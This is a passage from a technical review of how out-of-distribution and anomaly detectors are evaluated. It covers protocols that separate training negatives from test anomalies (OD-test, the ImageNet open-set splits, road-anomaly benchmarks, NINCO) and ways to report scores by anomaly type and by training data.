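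The test suggested above for real negatives, removing the overlapping classes and retraining, would also work here, but someone would first have to label the generated images. Doorenbos and colleagues report no such check in their main text. The 2026 paper on object detection in street scenes did check for overlap, which was easy because its outliers came from a fixed vocabulary. Checking is harder when the generator starts from an unnamed point between words, because someone has to look at each image to know what it shows.

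Using a language model to choose synthetic negatives raises a similar problem. If a developer prompts one for objects that might lie on a road but belong to none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, it will probably list boxes, tyres and animals, which the builders of the road benchmarks also chose. The list may be a good guide to real hazards, but a high benchmark score would still be weak evidence that the detector can recognise objects missing from both the list and the benchmark.

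## Test protocols that separate training negatives from test anomalies

Testing a detector on anomalies that differ from its training negatives can reveal whether it has specialised in those negatives, real or synthetic. Some protocols separate only individual images, while others separate object classes, whole datasets or types of signal.

### Testing on a third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test called OD-test that uses three datasets at a time. The source set D_s supplies the inliers, D_v supplies outliers for fitting the detector, and D_t supplies outliers for testing it. For each source set, the evaluator takes these steps:

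1. Train the method on the source's training images. This produces a family of possible detectors, such as one classifier combined with every possible confidence threshold.
2. Choose an outlier set D_v, and pick the detector in the family that best separates it from the source's validation images.
3. Measure that detector's accuracy on the source's test images and a different outlier set D_t, giving the two equal weight.
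4. Repeat for every other D_t and every other D_v, and average the accuracies.

If the detector scores images by their largest class probability, step 2 only sets a threshold. A binary classifier has far more parameters to fit, because it learns all its weights from the source set and D_v.

In Shafaei and colleagues' experiments, a binary classifier was almost perfect when its training and test outliers came from the same dataset. When the test outliers came from a third dataset, its average accuracy fell to 68%, where guessing gives 50%. If it still accepted 99% of the inliers, it caught only 37% of these unfamiliar outliers. Using the same outlier dataset for training and testing overestimated accuracy most for the methods with the most freedom to fit the training outliers, D_v. ODIN, which has only two settings and a threshold to fit, did best on realistic images, but its average accuracy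 was still below 80%.

The two-dataset figures average 46 pairs of datasets, and the OD-test figures average 308 triplets. *OD test*, the code page by Shafaei, Little and Schmidt, lists seven image datasets and two kinds of random noise as outliers, and six of the image datasets also serve as sources. These counts fit if four sources have eight possible outlier sets each and two have seven, since 4×8 + 2×7 = 46 and 4×8×7 + 2×7×6 = 308. The two with seven are probably CIFAR-10 and STL-10, each excluded as an outlier set for the other because they share nine of their ten classes.

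Judging by these numbers, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 probably still appear together as D_v and D_t when the inliers are, say, handwritten digits. OD-test thus keeps images and datasets apart, but some test outliers belong to the same classes as the training outliers. Shafaei and colleagues recommend datasets without shared labels for this reason. The 68% may therefore be too high for anomalies that the training outliers don't cover at all, although the average also includes narrow training outliers such as digits, to which Bevandić and colleagues objected. Because the 308 triplets reuse nine outlier sources, they are weaker evidence about a tenth source than their number implies.

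OD-test also measures whether the threshold works on new outliers, which AUROC ignores. Suppose inlier scores follow N(0,1), scores for D_v follow N(6,1) and scores for D_t follow N(2,1). The best threshold for separating the inliers from D_v is 3. At that threshold, the detector catches only 16% of D_t and its accuracy is 58%. A threshold of 1 would raise both figures to 84%. AUROC on D_t is 92% regardless of the threshold, so part of a drop under OD-test can come from a badly placed threshold rather than a poor ranking.

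The protocol prevents direct fitting to D_t, but researchers who rerun a public benchmark after every design change can still tune to its average. It also requires many runs. Shafaei and colleagues evaluated 34 method variants on all 308 triplets, for a total of 10,472 experiments. Most reuse a trained network, and a single graphics card is enough, but a binary classifier must be retrained for every pair of source and D_v.

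### Holding out images or whole datasets

A common check on a fitted detector is to test it on new images from the same outlier dataset. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much this check misses. They fitted detectors to the outputs of trained classifiers and compared two AUROCs for each outlier dataset t. The first, w(t), comes from a detector fitted on one half of t and tested on the other half. The second, h(t), comes from a detector fitted on all the other outlier datasets and tested on the same half of t. The inflation is the average difference over the set T of outlier datasets:

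$$I=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\big(w(t)-h(t)\big)$$

The table gives average AUROC in per cent over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 network designs.

| What Lee and Kang fitted | ImageNet, new images | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, new images | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| One constant | 89.9 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| Linear score from 13 summary measurements | 92.1 | 90.2 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
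| Small network on the same measurements | 93.4 | 89.8 | 87.6 | 79.8 |
| Linear score from all the classifier's features | 98.9 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On CIFAR-100, the last detector appears to gain 13.7 points from fitting, but on an unseen dataset it is 6.1 points worse than a score with no fitting. On ImageNet, its apparent gain falls from 9.8 points to 2.5 on an unseen dataset.

These results refine the explanation that Shafaei and colleagues gave. The last linear score is more inflated than the small network, even though it has only about 1,000 parameters and the network has about 140,000. Lee and Kang attribute this to the information the detector receives. In one control, they gave it an image's distances to all the class centres, either in a fixed order or sorted by size. Both lists contain the same numbers, but only the fixed order shows which classes the image is near, and it produced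 higher inflation on every network.

A simplified case shows why such information can mislead. Suppose inlier features are normally distributed with unit variance in every direction, and the anomalies in dataset t have the same distribution but with the mean shifted by a vector δ_t. A linear detector fitted on dataset u scores images by how far their features lie along the direction of δ_u. The mean scores of the inliers and of the anomalies in t differ by |δ_t| cos θ, where θ is the angle between δ_t and δ_u. If δ_t has length 3, AUROC is 98% when the shifts point the same way, 86% when they are 60 degrees apart and 50% when they are at right angles. Testing on new images from u can't reveal this loss, because θ is then zero.

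Tuning on outliers is not always harmful. Lee and Kang found no inflation on either benchmark when they chose the single constant on the separate validation dataset that the benchmark provides. More flexible fits inflated scores less as they added outlier datasets to the fitting data, and the inflation was still falling when they ran out of datasets. A detector trained on many more outlier datasets might therefore lose less than the table suggests.

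*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies the same design to classifiers that detect malicious prompts. It trains them on all but one dataset, tests them on the one left out, and compares this with leaving out a whole category of attack. Leaving out a dataset removes its recognisable style from the training data, but the same attack may still appear in another training dataset. Leaving out the attack category addresses that overlap.

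### Separating classes within ImageNet

If all the images come from one collection, a detector cannot succeed by recognising the collection. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2022) divides ImageNet-1K classes into known classes (the inliers), negative classes for training, and unknown classes that appear only in the test. It chooses the classes using WordNet, a tree of concepts in which a beagle is a kind of hunting dog, which is a kind of dog.

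| Protocol | Known | Negative | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | All 116 dog classes | 67 classes of other four-legged animals | 166 non-animal classes |
| P2 | 30 classes of hunting dog | 31 other classes of hunting dog | 55 classes of other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 classes of animals, plants and objects | 97 classes from the same broad categories | 164 classes from the same broad categories |

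The unknown classes are far from the known ones in P1, closer in P2 and closest in P3. Training uses 80% of the ImageNet training images of the known and negative classes, and validation uses the other 20%. Testing uses ImageNet's separate validation images, 50 per class. The negative classes appear in both training and testing, but with different images, so the protocols measure performance on covered and uncovered anomalies in the same run.

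Palechor and colleagues found that training on negatives helped a classifier reject the negative classes in all three protocols. It also helped the classifier reject unknown classes in P1, but brought no clear improvement in P2 or P3. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) then tested three training methods combined with five scoring methods on each protocol. One training method, the entropic open-set loss, pushes predictions on negatives towards a uniform distribution, as outlier exposure does. The table compares it with ordinary training for two anomaly scores, one based on the largest class probability and one on the largest logit, the network's raw output before conversion to probabilities. Figures are AUROC in per cent.

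| Protocol and score | Negative classes, ordinary training | Negative classes, trained on negatives | Unknown classes, ordinary training | Unknown classes, trained on negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, probability | 78.1 | 99.3 | 88.1 | 96.6 |
| P1, logit | 86.0 | 99.6 | 96.9 | 97.9 |
| P2, probability | 70.2 | 91.8 | 77.3 | 81.8 |
| P2, logit | 73.2 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 82.9 |
| P3, probability | 73.6 | 91.2 | 80.1 | 83.4 |
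| P3, logit | 72.0 | 91.5 | 83.6 | 83.4 |

With ordinary training, the unknown classes are easier to detect than the negative ones, so comparing scores on the two groups directly would understate the specialisation. Comparing how much each group gains from training on negatives is more informative. With the probability score, this training added 18 to 22 points on the negative classes and 3 to 9 on the unknown ones. With the logit score, it added 14 to 19 points on the negative classes, but the change on the unknown classes ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 2.

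Bisgin and colleagues strongly discourage using AUROC here because it doesn't measure whether the classifier labels the known images correctly. They prefer to fix the share of anomalies that the system accepts, then measure the share of known images that it both accepts and labels correctly. By this measure too, training on negatives helped mostly with anomalies from classes seen in training. With the logit score and 10% of anomalies accepted, it raised the share of known images accepted and labeled correctly by 18 to 30 points when the anomalies came from negative classes. When the anomalies came from unknown classes, that share changed by +1.7, −0.5 and +3.8 points in P1, P2 and P3.

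The protocols use separate images and class labels for negatives and unknowns, but the two groups can still look alike. In P3, an unknown class can be closely related to a negative one, and Palechor and colleagues acknowledge that classes far apart in WordNet do not always look different. Standard ImageNet weights have also been trained on the unknown classes, so a fair test requires training from scratch. These experiments trained a network for 120 epochs for each loss and protocol.

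Validation uses only known and negative classes, so the unknown classes don't influence the settings. But settings chosen on negatives may suit the unknown classes poorly. Bisgin and colleagues suspect this happened with the Extreme Value Machine, a method that models distances between classes. In P1, after training on negatives, it accepted and correctly labelled only 3% of known images at the threshold where it accepted 1% of unknown anomalies, compared with 41% for the simple probability score. However, it also did much worse than the simple score on negative classes, so poor transfer of the settings is not the whole explanation.

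In industrial inspection, Ding and colleagues use a similar separation with far fewer negatives. In their general setting, the one or ten training defects come from any of the test classes. In their hard setting, all the training defects come from one class, and the test excludes that class. The hard setting therefore measures detection of defect classes absent from training. But comparing the two settings doesn't isolate the effect of seeing test classes in training, because the variety of training defects also changes.

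### Exchanging near and far anomalies

For time series, Lunardi and colleagues separate anomalies by type of signal. Their benchmark uses 158 datasets, each in turn as the inliers. Datasets of the same type, such as other heart recordings, are near anomalies, and all others are far. If the test anomalies are near, the negatives come from the far group, and the other way round:

$$D_{\mathrm{aux}}=\begin{cases}D_{\mathrm{far}} & \text{if the test uses } D_{\mathrm{near}}\\ D_{\mathrm{near}} & \text{if the test uses } D_{\mathrm{far}}\end{cases}$$

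This exchange rule separates training negatives from test anomalies more strictly than a simple split by dataset. The archives contain families of closely related datasets, such as three that record different axes of the same cricket gestures. The datasets in each family share a type label, so they always fall on the same side of the split.

Under the rule, negatives helped less reliably than on standard image benchmarks. All figures here are the share of anomalies a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of inliers. With multichannel data, far negatives reduced this share from 6.1% to 4.9% on near anomalies for HyperTF, the method Lunardi and colleagues propose, but near negatives raised it from 3.3% to 4.2% on far anomalies. The whole increase came from the less common signal types, where the share rose from 1.3% to 5.6%, while it fell slightly for the five largest types. With outlier exposure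 and the usual probability score, the detector accepted 76.1% of near anomalies, compared with 62.5% for an ordinary classifier trained without negatives.

Similar recordings can end up in both the training negatives and the test anomalies if the signal-type labels overlap. For example, the benchmark labels hand gestures as human activity and inline skating as motion, though both are human movement. It also converts every non-inlier recording to the length and number of channels of the inliers, repeating channels when there are too few. A detector could learn to recognise repeated channels in the negatives and then flag test anomalies because they have them too, even if the two sets contain different signal types.

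The rule also changes the type and quantity of negatives together, because the near pool is usually much smaller than the far pool. It requires two detectors for each inlier dataset, one for near tests and one for far tests. A developer who deploys a single detector would probably train it on both pools, and neither score measures that detector's performance. The benchmark also doesn't measure the specialisation it avoids, which would require a comparison run with negatives and test anomalies from the same group.

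### The known-distribution ceiling

That comparison run would provide a ceiling, the score a detector reaches if its developer has examples of the kinds of anomaly it will be tested on. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* treats its extra-class detector as approximately such a ceiling. With photographs of apple leaves in five conditions as inliers, that detector had an AUROC of 100% on cars and textures and 99.9% on flowers. Outlier exposure reached 87.3% on cars, 93.3% on textures and 82.6% on flowers.

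However, the split does not match the idea of a known distribution. The extra-class detector was trained on 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a set of images from outside the ImageNet-1K classes. The test anomalies came from three other datasets and, according to the paper, do not overlap with the training negatives. Outlier exposure used the same 1,600 negatives, so its lower scores cannot result from less information about the test anomalies. The two detectors differ in their loss, anomaly score and initialisation.

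The detector therefore achieved a near-perfect result on new datasets, but the task was easy. All the inliers are leaf photographs from one collection, so almost any difference in subject, camera or image processing could separate them from cars and flowers. Leaves from other crops would be a harder test. The study also reports the best configuration from small searches without saying which images were used to choose it, so it could have been tuned to the test anomalies.

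A protocol measures a true ceiling only if it trains and tests the detector on different images of the same kinds of anomaly. Lee and Kang's half-and-half split meets this condition, as do the negative classes in the ImageNet protocols. In both cases, the training and test images also share a source, so the ceiling includes whatever the detector gains from recognising that source.

### Deployers who know the likely anomalies

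A protocol that always separates training negatives from test anomalies can understate a detector's performance when the deployer knows which anomalies to expect. Bisgin and colleagues accept this point and recommend training on the kinds of anomaly most likely to occur in use, when these are known. Shafaei and colleagues assume that collecting representative outliers is not always practical, which allows for cases where it is.

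In the P2 results with the logit score, ordinary training has a higher AUROC on unknown classes (85.2%) than training on negatives (82.9%), so a test that uses only unknown classes would rank it higher. But suppose that 90% of the anomalies in deployment belong to the negative classes and the rest to the unknown ones. The expected AUROC is then 91.5% with training on negatives and 74.4% without, so a deployer who relied on the separated test would choose the wrong detector. Training on negatives has the higher expected AUROC whenever the negative classes make up more than about 10% of the anomalies.

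Knowledge of the likely anomalies should come from where the detector will be used, for example from a record of what past systems failed to handle, rather than from a list of benchmark classes. Even a good record covers only what has happened so far. The images should also be split by date or site, since new photographs of a familiar object may come from another camera or season. A deployer may care most about rare anomalies if a single miss could do serious harm. It makes sense to run both the separated test and the one that allows overlap, then choose between detectors by the expected mix of familiar and new anomalies.

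### A worked protocol

Suppose a developer wants to know how a new detector for the apple-leaf classifier will handle unfamiliar photographs. The following protocol combines the designs above.

1. **Group the anomalies by content before training.** The groups might be leaves of other crops, flowers and fruit, hands and tools, animals, and vehicles and buildings. Each group should contain images from at least two sources. The developer also collects a sixth group, perhaps insects and nests, and sets it aside.
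2. **Remove easy clues.** Delete duplicate images across all the sets, and resize and compress inliers and anomalies in the same way. Check whether the starting weights came from a dataset that contains the test groups, and report it if so.
3. **Split the inliers into four parts.** These are for training, choosing settings, setting the threshold and final testing. Splitting by orchard prevents photographs of the same tree from landing in two parts.
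4. **Rotate the groups.** In each run, three groups supply the negatives, a fourth serves to choose settings such as the loss weight, and the fifth is the test. Five runs test every group once.
5. **Add two comparisons.** In a matched run, images of the test group from a different source replace some of the negatives, with the total number unchanged. Another run uses no negatives at all.
6. **Set the threshold on inliers alone.** Decide how many false alarms are tolerable, such as 5%, and find the score that 5% of the threshold-setting leaves exceed. Then fix the threshold before looking at any test anomalies.
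7. **Test the sixth group once.** Do this after all design choices are final. If the result leads to a change in the detector, the next version needs a new group.

The fourth step prevents negatives and test anomalies from overlapping in content and keeps the test group out of the tuning. Some resemblance will remain, such as between other crops' leaves and the foliage around flowers, so the groups should be as distinct as the application allows. With three random starts, the rotation takes 15 training runs, the matched comparison another 15, and the version without negatives three, or 33 in total. A developer who cannot do that many runs could use one random start, which takes 11 runs but doesn't show how much the results vary by chance.

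The developer should set the threshold using inliers because they can be sampled properly, whereas any set of anomalies is partly a guess. In the OD-test example above, a threshold that allows 5% false alarms would catch 64% of D_t instead of 16%. With 2,000 inlier leaves for setting the threshold, the developer picks the score that flags the highest-scoring 100, and the actual false-alarm rate should be between about 4% and 6% if the photographs are independent. The final test leaves show whether that rate holds in other orchards. Every retrained detector needs its own threshold because training changes the scale of the scores.

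Suppose the detector catches 50% of a group with no negatives, 62% with negatives from other groups and 85% in the matched run. Of the 35-point improvement, 12 points carry over to an unfamiliar kind of anomaly and 23 depend on training with examples of it. A deployer who expects that group should add it to the negatives and can plan for a detection rate closer to 85%, while one who doesn't expect it should plan for 62%.

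The developer should also report recall for each group, since an average over five groups is an imprecise estimate of recall on new groups. If recall is 90%, 80%, 70%, 50% and 30%, the average is 64%, with a standard error of about 11 points. Adding more groups would reduce that error, but taking more photographs of the same animals and tools would barely reduce it.

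## Reporting scores by anomaly type and by training data

The protocols above require training every detector several times. Without retraining detectors or building a new test set, an evaluator can still make a benchmark more informative by recording what data each detector trained on and reporting its scores separately for each type of anomaly.

### Ranking detectors by their training data

Fishyscapes requires everyone who submits a detector to declare whether they trained it on outliers, and its organisers check the answer against the linked publication. The answer is only yes or no, so a reader has to consult the publication to find out which dataset the outliers came from. In the December 2020 results, the best detector on every Fishyscapes test set had been trained on outliers.

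The 2025 review *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* also marks outlier exposure as yes or no for two other road benchmarks. The table gives the best result in each group, in per cent. F1 is an object-level score explained below.

| Test set and measure | Best with outlier exposure | Best without |
|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21, AP | 95.1 | 88.9 |
| RoadObstacle21, F1 | 78.4 | 51.0 |
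| Filtered LostAndFound, AP | 83.7 | 85.1 |
| Filtered LostAndFound, F1 | 72.6 | 51.1 |

The gap between detectors trained with and without outlier exposure depends heavily on the measure. On LostAndFound, those trained without it score 1 point higher in AP but 21 points lower in F1.

These detectors differ in much more than their negatives. The review also compares more similar detectors, which all use the same pretrained image network, DINOv2. Scoring pixels by how spread out the predicted probabilities are gave an AP of 42.7% on RoadObstacle21 and 36.9% on LostAndFound. Training with COCO negatives raised these figures to 81.5% and 85.4%. COCO has few classes that match LostAndFound's boxes and car parts, so much of the gain there probably doesn't come from shared classes. Scoring by the largest logit reached 60.2% on LostAndFound without negatives, so part of the gain was possible without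 them.

SAFe (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026), a detector that uses no training negatives, had set a new best result on RoadObstacle21 by September 2026. It also set a new best result on OoDIS, which scores individual objects. SAFe estimates how common an image region's features, taken from the pretrained network DINOv3, are within each known class. A pretrained segmentation model, SAM3, groups the resulting scores into objects. These results suggest that good object outlines can make up for a lack of negatives, and that the F1 gaps in the table may partly reflect how the detectors form objects.

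Image classifiers need a similar separation. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides a benchmark and a public leaderboard for them. Shen and colleagues found that outlier exposure beat the best detector without negatives on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, so its place in a merged ranking would depend on the inlier dataset.

### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Sources do not consistently label detectors as trained on real negatives. Grcić and colleagues list SynBoost as trained on them, whereas the 2025 review lists it as having no outlier exposure. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) sorts competing detectors into finer groups, such as those with extra training outliers and those with auxiliary models. It describes RbA only as retrieval-based, although the version that leads the review's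 RoadObstacle21 table used outlier exposure.

A method listed as using no outlier data may still rely on extensive pretraining. In *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation*, Reichard, Brasch and colleagues (2025) compare their CLIP-based detector, Clipomaly, only with methods that use no explicit outlier data. Clipomaly's best version, which also uses a pretrained image-tagging model, has the highest AP in their RoadAnomaly table, 84.7%. The table lists UNO at 82.4%, which matches the score of the version trained on synthetic negatives. UNO reached 88.5% when trained with real negatives. Reichard and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's pretraining data contain diverse concepts, from which the detector may indirectly learn about anomalies.

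Developers can also supply information about anomalies in other ways. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* separately reports a version of its detector that gets better results by using prompts that describe anomalies. SAFe uses validation images that contain anomalies to put its density estimates on a common scale. Leaderboard entries would therefore be more useful if they named the source of the negatives, the pretrained models, any anomaly prompts and any anomalies used for tuning. Readers could then filter the ranking by any of these.

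### Removing inliers from the test classes

Scores by anomaly type are meaningful only if the test images really are anomalies. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of several test sets for ImageNet-1K classifiers. They found objects from the 1,000 known classes in 59.5% of the images from a Places subset, 57.0% from Species and 20.2% from ImageNet-O. Some test classes overlapped with known ones, such as "hayfield", because "hay" is an ImageNet class. Other images happened to contain a known object, such as a zebra in a photograph labelled "striped".

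Images that contain known objects but are labeled as anomalies can make a better detector look worse. Suppose 57% of the anomaly test images contain known objects. Detector A accepts 90% of those images and 20% of the genuine anomalies, so it appears to accept 59.9% of anomalies. Detector B accepts 50% of the images with known objects and 40% of the genuine anomalies, so it appears to accept 45.7%, even though it misses twice as many genuine anomalies as A. On Species, removing the contaminated images lowered the measured share of anomalies accepted by 33.2 percentage points for a detector based on feature distances and by 25.6 points for one based on the largest class probability.

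Contamination may also affect training. Five of the test sets came from ImageNet-21K, and between 20% and 53% of their images contained known objects. Shen and colleagues took their ImageNet negatives from the same collection. If those negatives also contain known objects, outlier exposure trained the classifier to be uncertain about its own classes, which may help explain why the method did poorly there.

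Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built a cleaner test set, NINCO. They first used dictionary definitions and biological classifications to exclude any class that could fit an ImageNet label. They rejected the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet has an "orangutan" class, but the northern elephant seal would qualify because it is not a sea lion. They then looked at every image, with a classifier's five most likely ImageNet classes shown as a reminder. They removed an image if an object from an ImageNet class was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if the intended object was missing. This left 5,879 images in 64 classes.

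Every NINCO image has a class label, so researchers can see which anomalies a detector misses and which known class it confuses them with. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein tested eleven detection methods on many networks and found that few consistently improved on using the largest class probability as the score. Pretraining on larger datasets generally helped, but the type of pretraining made a large difference.

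### Unit tests

NINCO includes "unit tests", synthetic images that look nothing like photographs. They check for specific weaknesses that could matter in practice, for example if a camera fails. With its threshold set to accept 95% of inliers, a detector fails a test if it accepts more than a chosen share of the test's images. The suggested limit is 10%.

Counting failed tests reveals a serious weakness that averaging over easy tests can hide. Suppose one detector accepts every image in one of ten tests and none in the other nine, while another accepts 10% of the images in each test. Both accept 10% on average, but the first fails one test and the second fails none. Many detectors did poorly on these supposedly easy images, particularly some that did well on natural photographs. Outlier exposure can leave the same kind of weakness, as it did in the Tiny ImageNet classifier that still did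 poorly on random noise.

### Counting objects instead of pixels

For their object-level score, Chan and colleagues measure how well the predicted regions cover each connected anomalous region k:

$$\mathrm{sIoU}(k)=\frac{|k\cap \hat K(k)|}{|(k\cup \hat K(k))\setminus A(k)|}$$

Here K̂(k) contains the predicted regions that touch k, and A(k) contains the pixels of the other true objects. Suppose one predicted region covers two 100-pixel boxes and the 10 pixels between them. The ordinary overlap score, intersection over union, is 100/210, or 48%, for each box. Leaving out the other box raises it to 100/110, or 91%. This adjustment suits a driver, who needs to know that something is in the way but not how many boxes there are. OoDIS, however, requires detectors to separate the objects.

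An object counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a threshold τ. A predicted region counts as a false alarm if the share of it that lies on true anomalies is τ or less. With TP objects found, FN missed and FP false alarms,

$$F_1(\tau)=\frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FP}+\mathrm{FN}}$$

SegmentMeIfYouCan averages the component-level F1 over eleven thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75. In a test with one anomaly of 90,000 pixels and nine of 1,000 pixels each, a detector that finds only the large one, perfectly and without false alarms, has a pixel recall of 91% but a component-level F1 of 18%.

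F1 still gives more weight to types with more objects. The filtered LostAndFound set has 1,709 labelled objects but only seven categories, and many of its images are frames from the same videos, so the same object can be counted many times. RoadObstacle21 is more varied, with 388 objects of 31 types, but has only about 12 objects per type. If a detector finds 80% of the objects of a type on average, the rate measured on 12 independent objects has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

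### Controlled comparisons on Indian roads

*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) introduces ISSU, a road dataset that labels both the 19 Cityscapes classes and anomalies. It has 3,436 training images and 980 still test images from Indian roads, plus 1,140 labelled frames from dashcam videos. Evaluators can measure the effect of changing the streets used for training, the camera, the lighting or the size of the anomalies.

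Laskar and colleagues tested three detectors with and without outlier data. The table shows the change from adding outlier data, in per cent, for detectors trained on the ISSU streets.

| Test images and detector | AP | Recall at 5% false alarms | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images, RbA | 75.7 → 79.1 | 93.6 → 95.9 | 73.4 → 3.9 |
| Still images, EAM | 77.1 → 76.8 | 94.4 → 96.1 | 5.9 → 4.2 |
| Still images, PEBAL | 69.9 → 64.5 | 93.3 → 95.7 | 9.2 → 4.4 |
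| Dashcam, RbA | 36.5 → 37.7 | 75.2 → 76.6 | 94.9 → 29.4 |
| Dashcam, EAM | 45.2 → 38.7 | 81.8 → 84.4 | 92.9 → 91.4 |
| Dashcam, PEBAL | 32.4 → 23.6 | 74.9 → 77.1 | 92.6 → 24.7 |

Outlier data raised recall by 1 to 3 points in all six comparisons but lowered AP in four of them. The benefit also depends on the inliers. When RbA trained on Cityscapes streets instead, outlier data raised its AP on the still images from 43.3% to 56.4%.

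The fall in RbA's FPR95 from 73.4% to 3.9% with outlier data overstates how much the detector improved. Without outlier data, it already caught 93.6% of anomalous pixels at 5% false alarms, but raising that to 95% made it flag most of the inliers. Even with outlier data and a good overall FPR95, RbA did badly in poor conditions such as rain, fog and darkness, where its FPR95 was 74.4%, compared with 3.4% in daylight.

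The ranking of detectors also changes with anomaly size. On the smallest anomalies in the still images, PixOOD, which uses no outlier data, had an F1 of 22%, compared with 17% for EAM trained with outlier data. On very large anomalies, PixOOD had 20% and EAM had 68%. PixOOD scores individual locations while EAM scores whole regions, so the outlier data may have little to do with this reversal.

ISSU gives all its anomalies one label, so it does not directly measure coverage. The anomalies include tyres, animals, traffic cones, piles of sand and deep potholes. Someone would have to label these types separately to find out whether negatives from COCO, which has several animal classes but no potholes, help more with the animals.

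### Summarising results by type

It is hard to choose a detector from a table with dozens of anomaly types. An equal-weight average counts every type equally, however many test examples it has, while a worst-type score is the lowest result for any type. The two scores can lead to opposite choices. The table shows both, in per cent, calculated from the recall figures in the clothing experiment of Ye and colleagues.

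| Training negatives | Average over nine classes | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 9 |
| Shirts | 43 | 7 |
| Sneakers | 51 | 11 |
| Half shirts, half sneakers | 70 | 5 |

The mixture has the best average but the lowest worst-class score. Choosing the detector with the highest worst-class score would mean using sneakers as negatives, which raises that score by six points but reduces recall on pullovers from 90% to 13%. The worst-class score is useful as a warning, or as a minimum requirement when missing any type of anomaly would be dangerous, but it is a poor way to choose between detectors that all fail on some type.

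An equal-weight average depends on how the evaluator divides anomalies into types. Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 98% on animals and 75% on boxes, while detector B has 88% on both. A's average is 86.5%, so B ranks higher. If the evaluator splits animals into dogs, cats and horses, A's average rises to 92.3% and A ranks first. NINCO has the same problem because 37 of its 64 classes come from Species or iNaturalist, which consist of photographs of living things. Evaluators should define the types before seeing any results.

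The measured recall on the worst anomaly type also tends to be lower than the true recall. NINCO has about 92 images per class. If a detector had a true recall of 80% on all 64 classes, chance alone would make the lowest measured recall about 70%. An evaluator can avoid this bias by using half the images to identify the worst class and the other half to measure recall on it.

A third option is to plot the score against the share of covered anomalies. For AUROC, or for recall at a fixed false-positive rate, the plot is a straight line from the score on uncovered anomalies to the score on covered ones. For FPR95, the evaluator has to recalculate the score for each mix, and for AP, the overall share of anomalies should stay fixed. The plot should always include a detector trained without negatives, because the covered anomalies may be inherently harder to detect, as they were in the ImageNet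 protocols.

### Measuring coverage

Comparing class names is the simplest way to decide which anomalies the training data covers, but it misses visual resemblance, such as that between COCO's cats and a leopard, and unlabelled content. COCO has no class for boxes, but a COCO photograph of a kitchen may well show some. Unlabelled content matters little if developers paste in only labelled objects. If they train on whole COCO images, as Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk did, the network can learn from everything in the picture. The contamination of ImageNet's test sets shows how common unlabelled content can be.

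Wang, Vaze and Han used the feature distance from each anomaly to its nearest negatives, which does not depend on names. To choose a cut-off, the evaluator can set aside some negatives and measure their distances to the rest. An anomaly then counts as covered if its distance is no greater than, say, the 95th percentile of those held-out distances.

A detector can miss an anomaly close to the negatives if the anomaly is also close to the inliers. In the one-dimensional example with inliers around 0 and negatives around 4, anomalies at 1 and 7 are equally far from the centre of the negatives. The detector easily catches the one at 7 but misses the one at 1, which lies among the inliers. Evaluators should therefore also measure the distance to the inliers and compare anomalies at similar distances from them.

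The choice of network also affects which images count as similar. Because ImageNet has far more classes of dog than of carton, a network trained on it may exaggerate differences between dogs and understate those between boxes. It may also place two images close together because they have the same resolution or background. If the features come from the detector itself, training on negatives may have pulled the anomalies it detects towards those negatives. Coverage would then partly measure the detector's success instead of helping to explain it. Using a separate network avoids this problem, and repeating the analysis with a second one shows whether the result depends on the choice of network.
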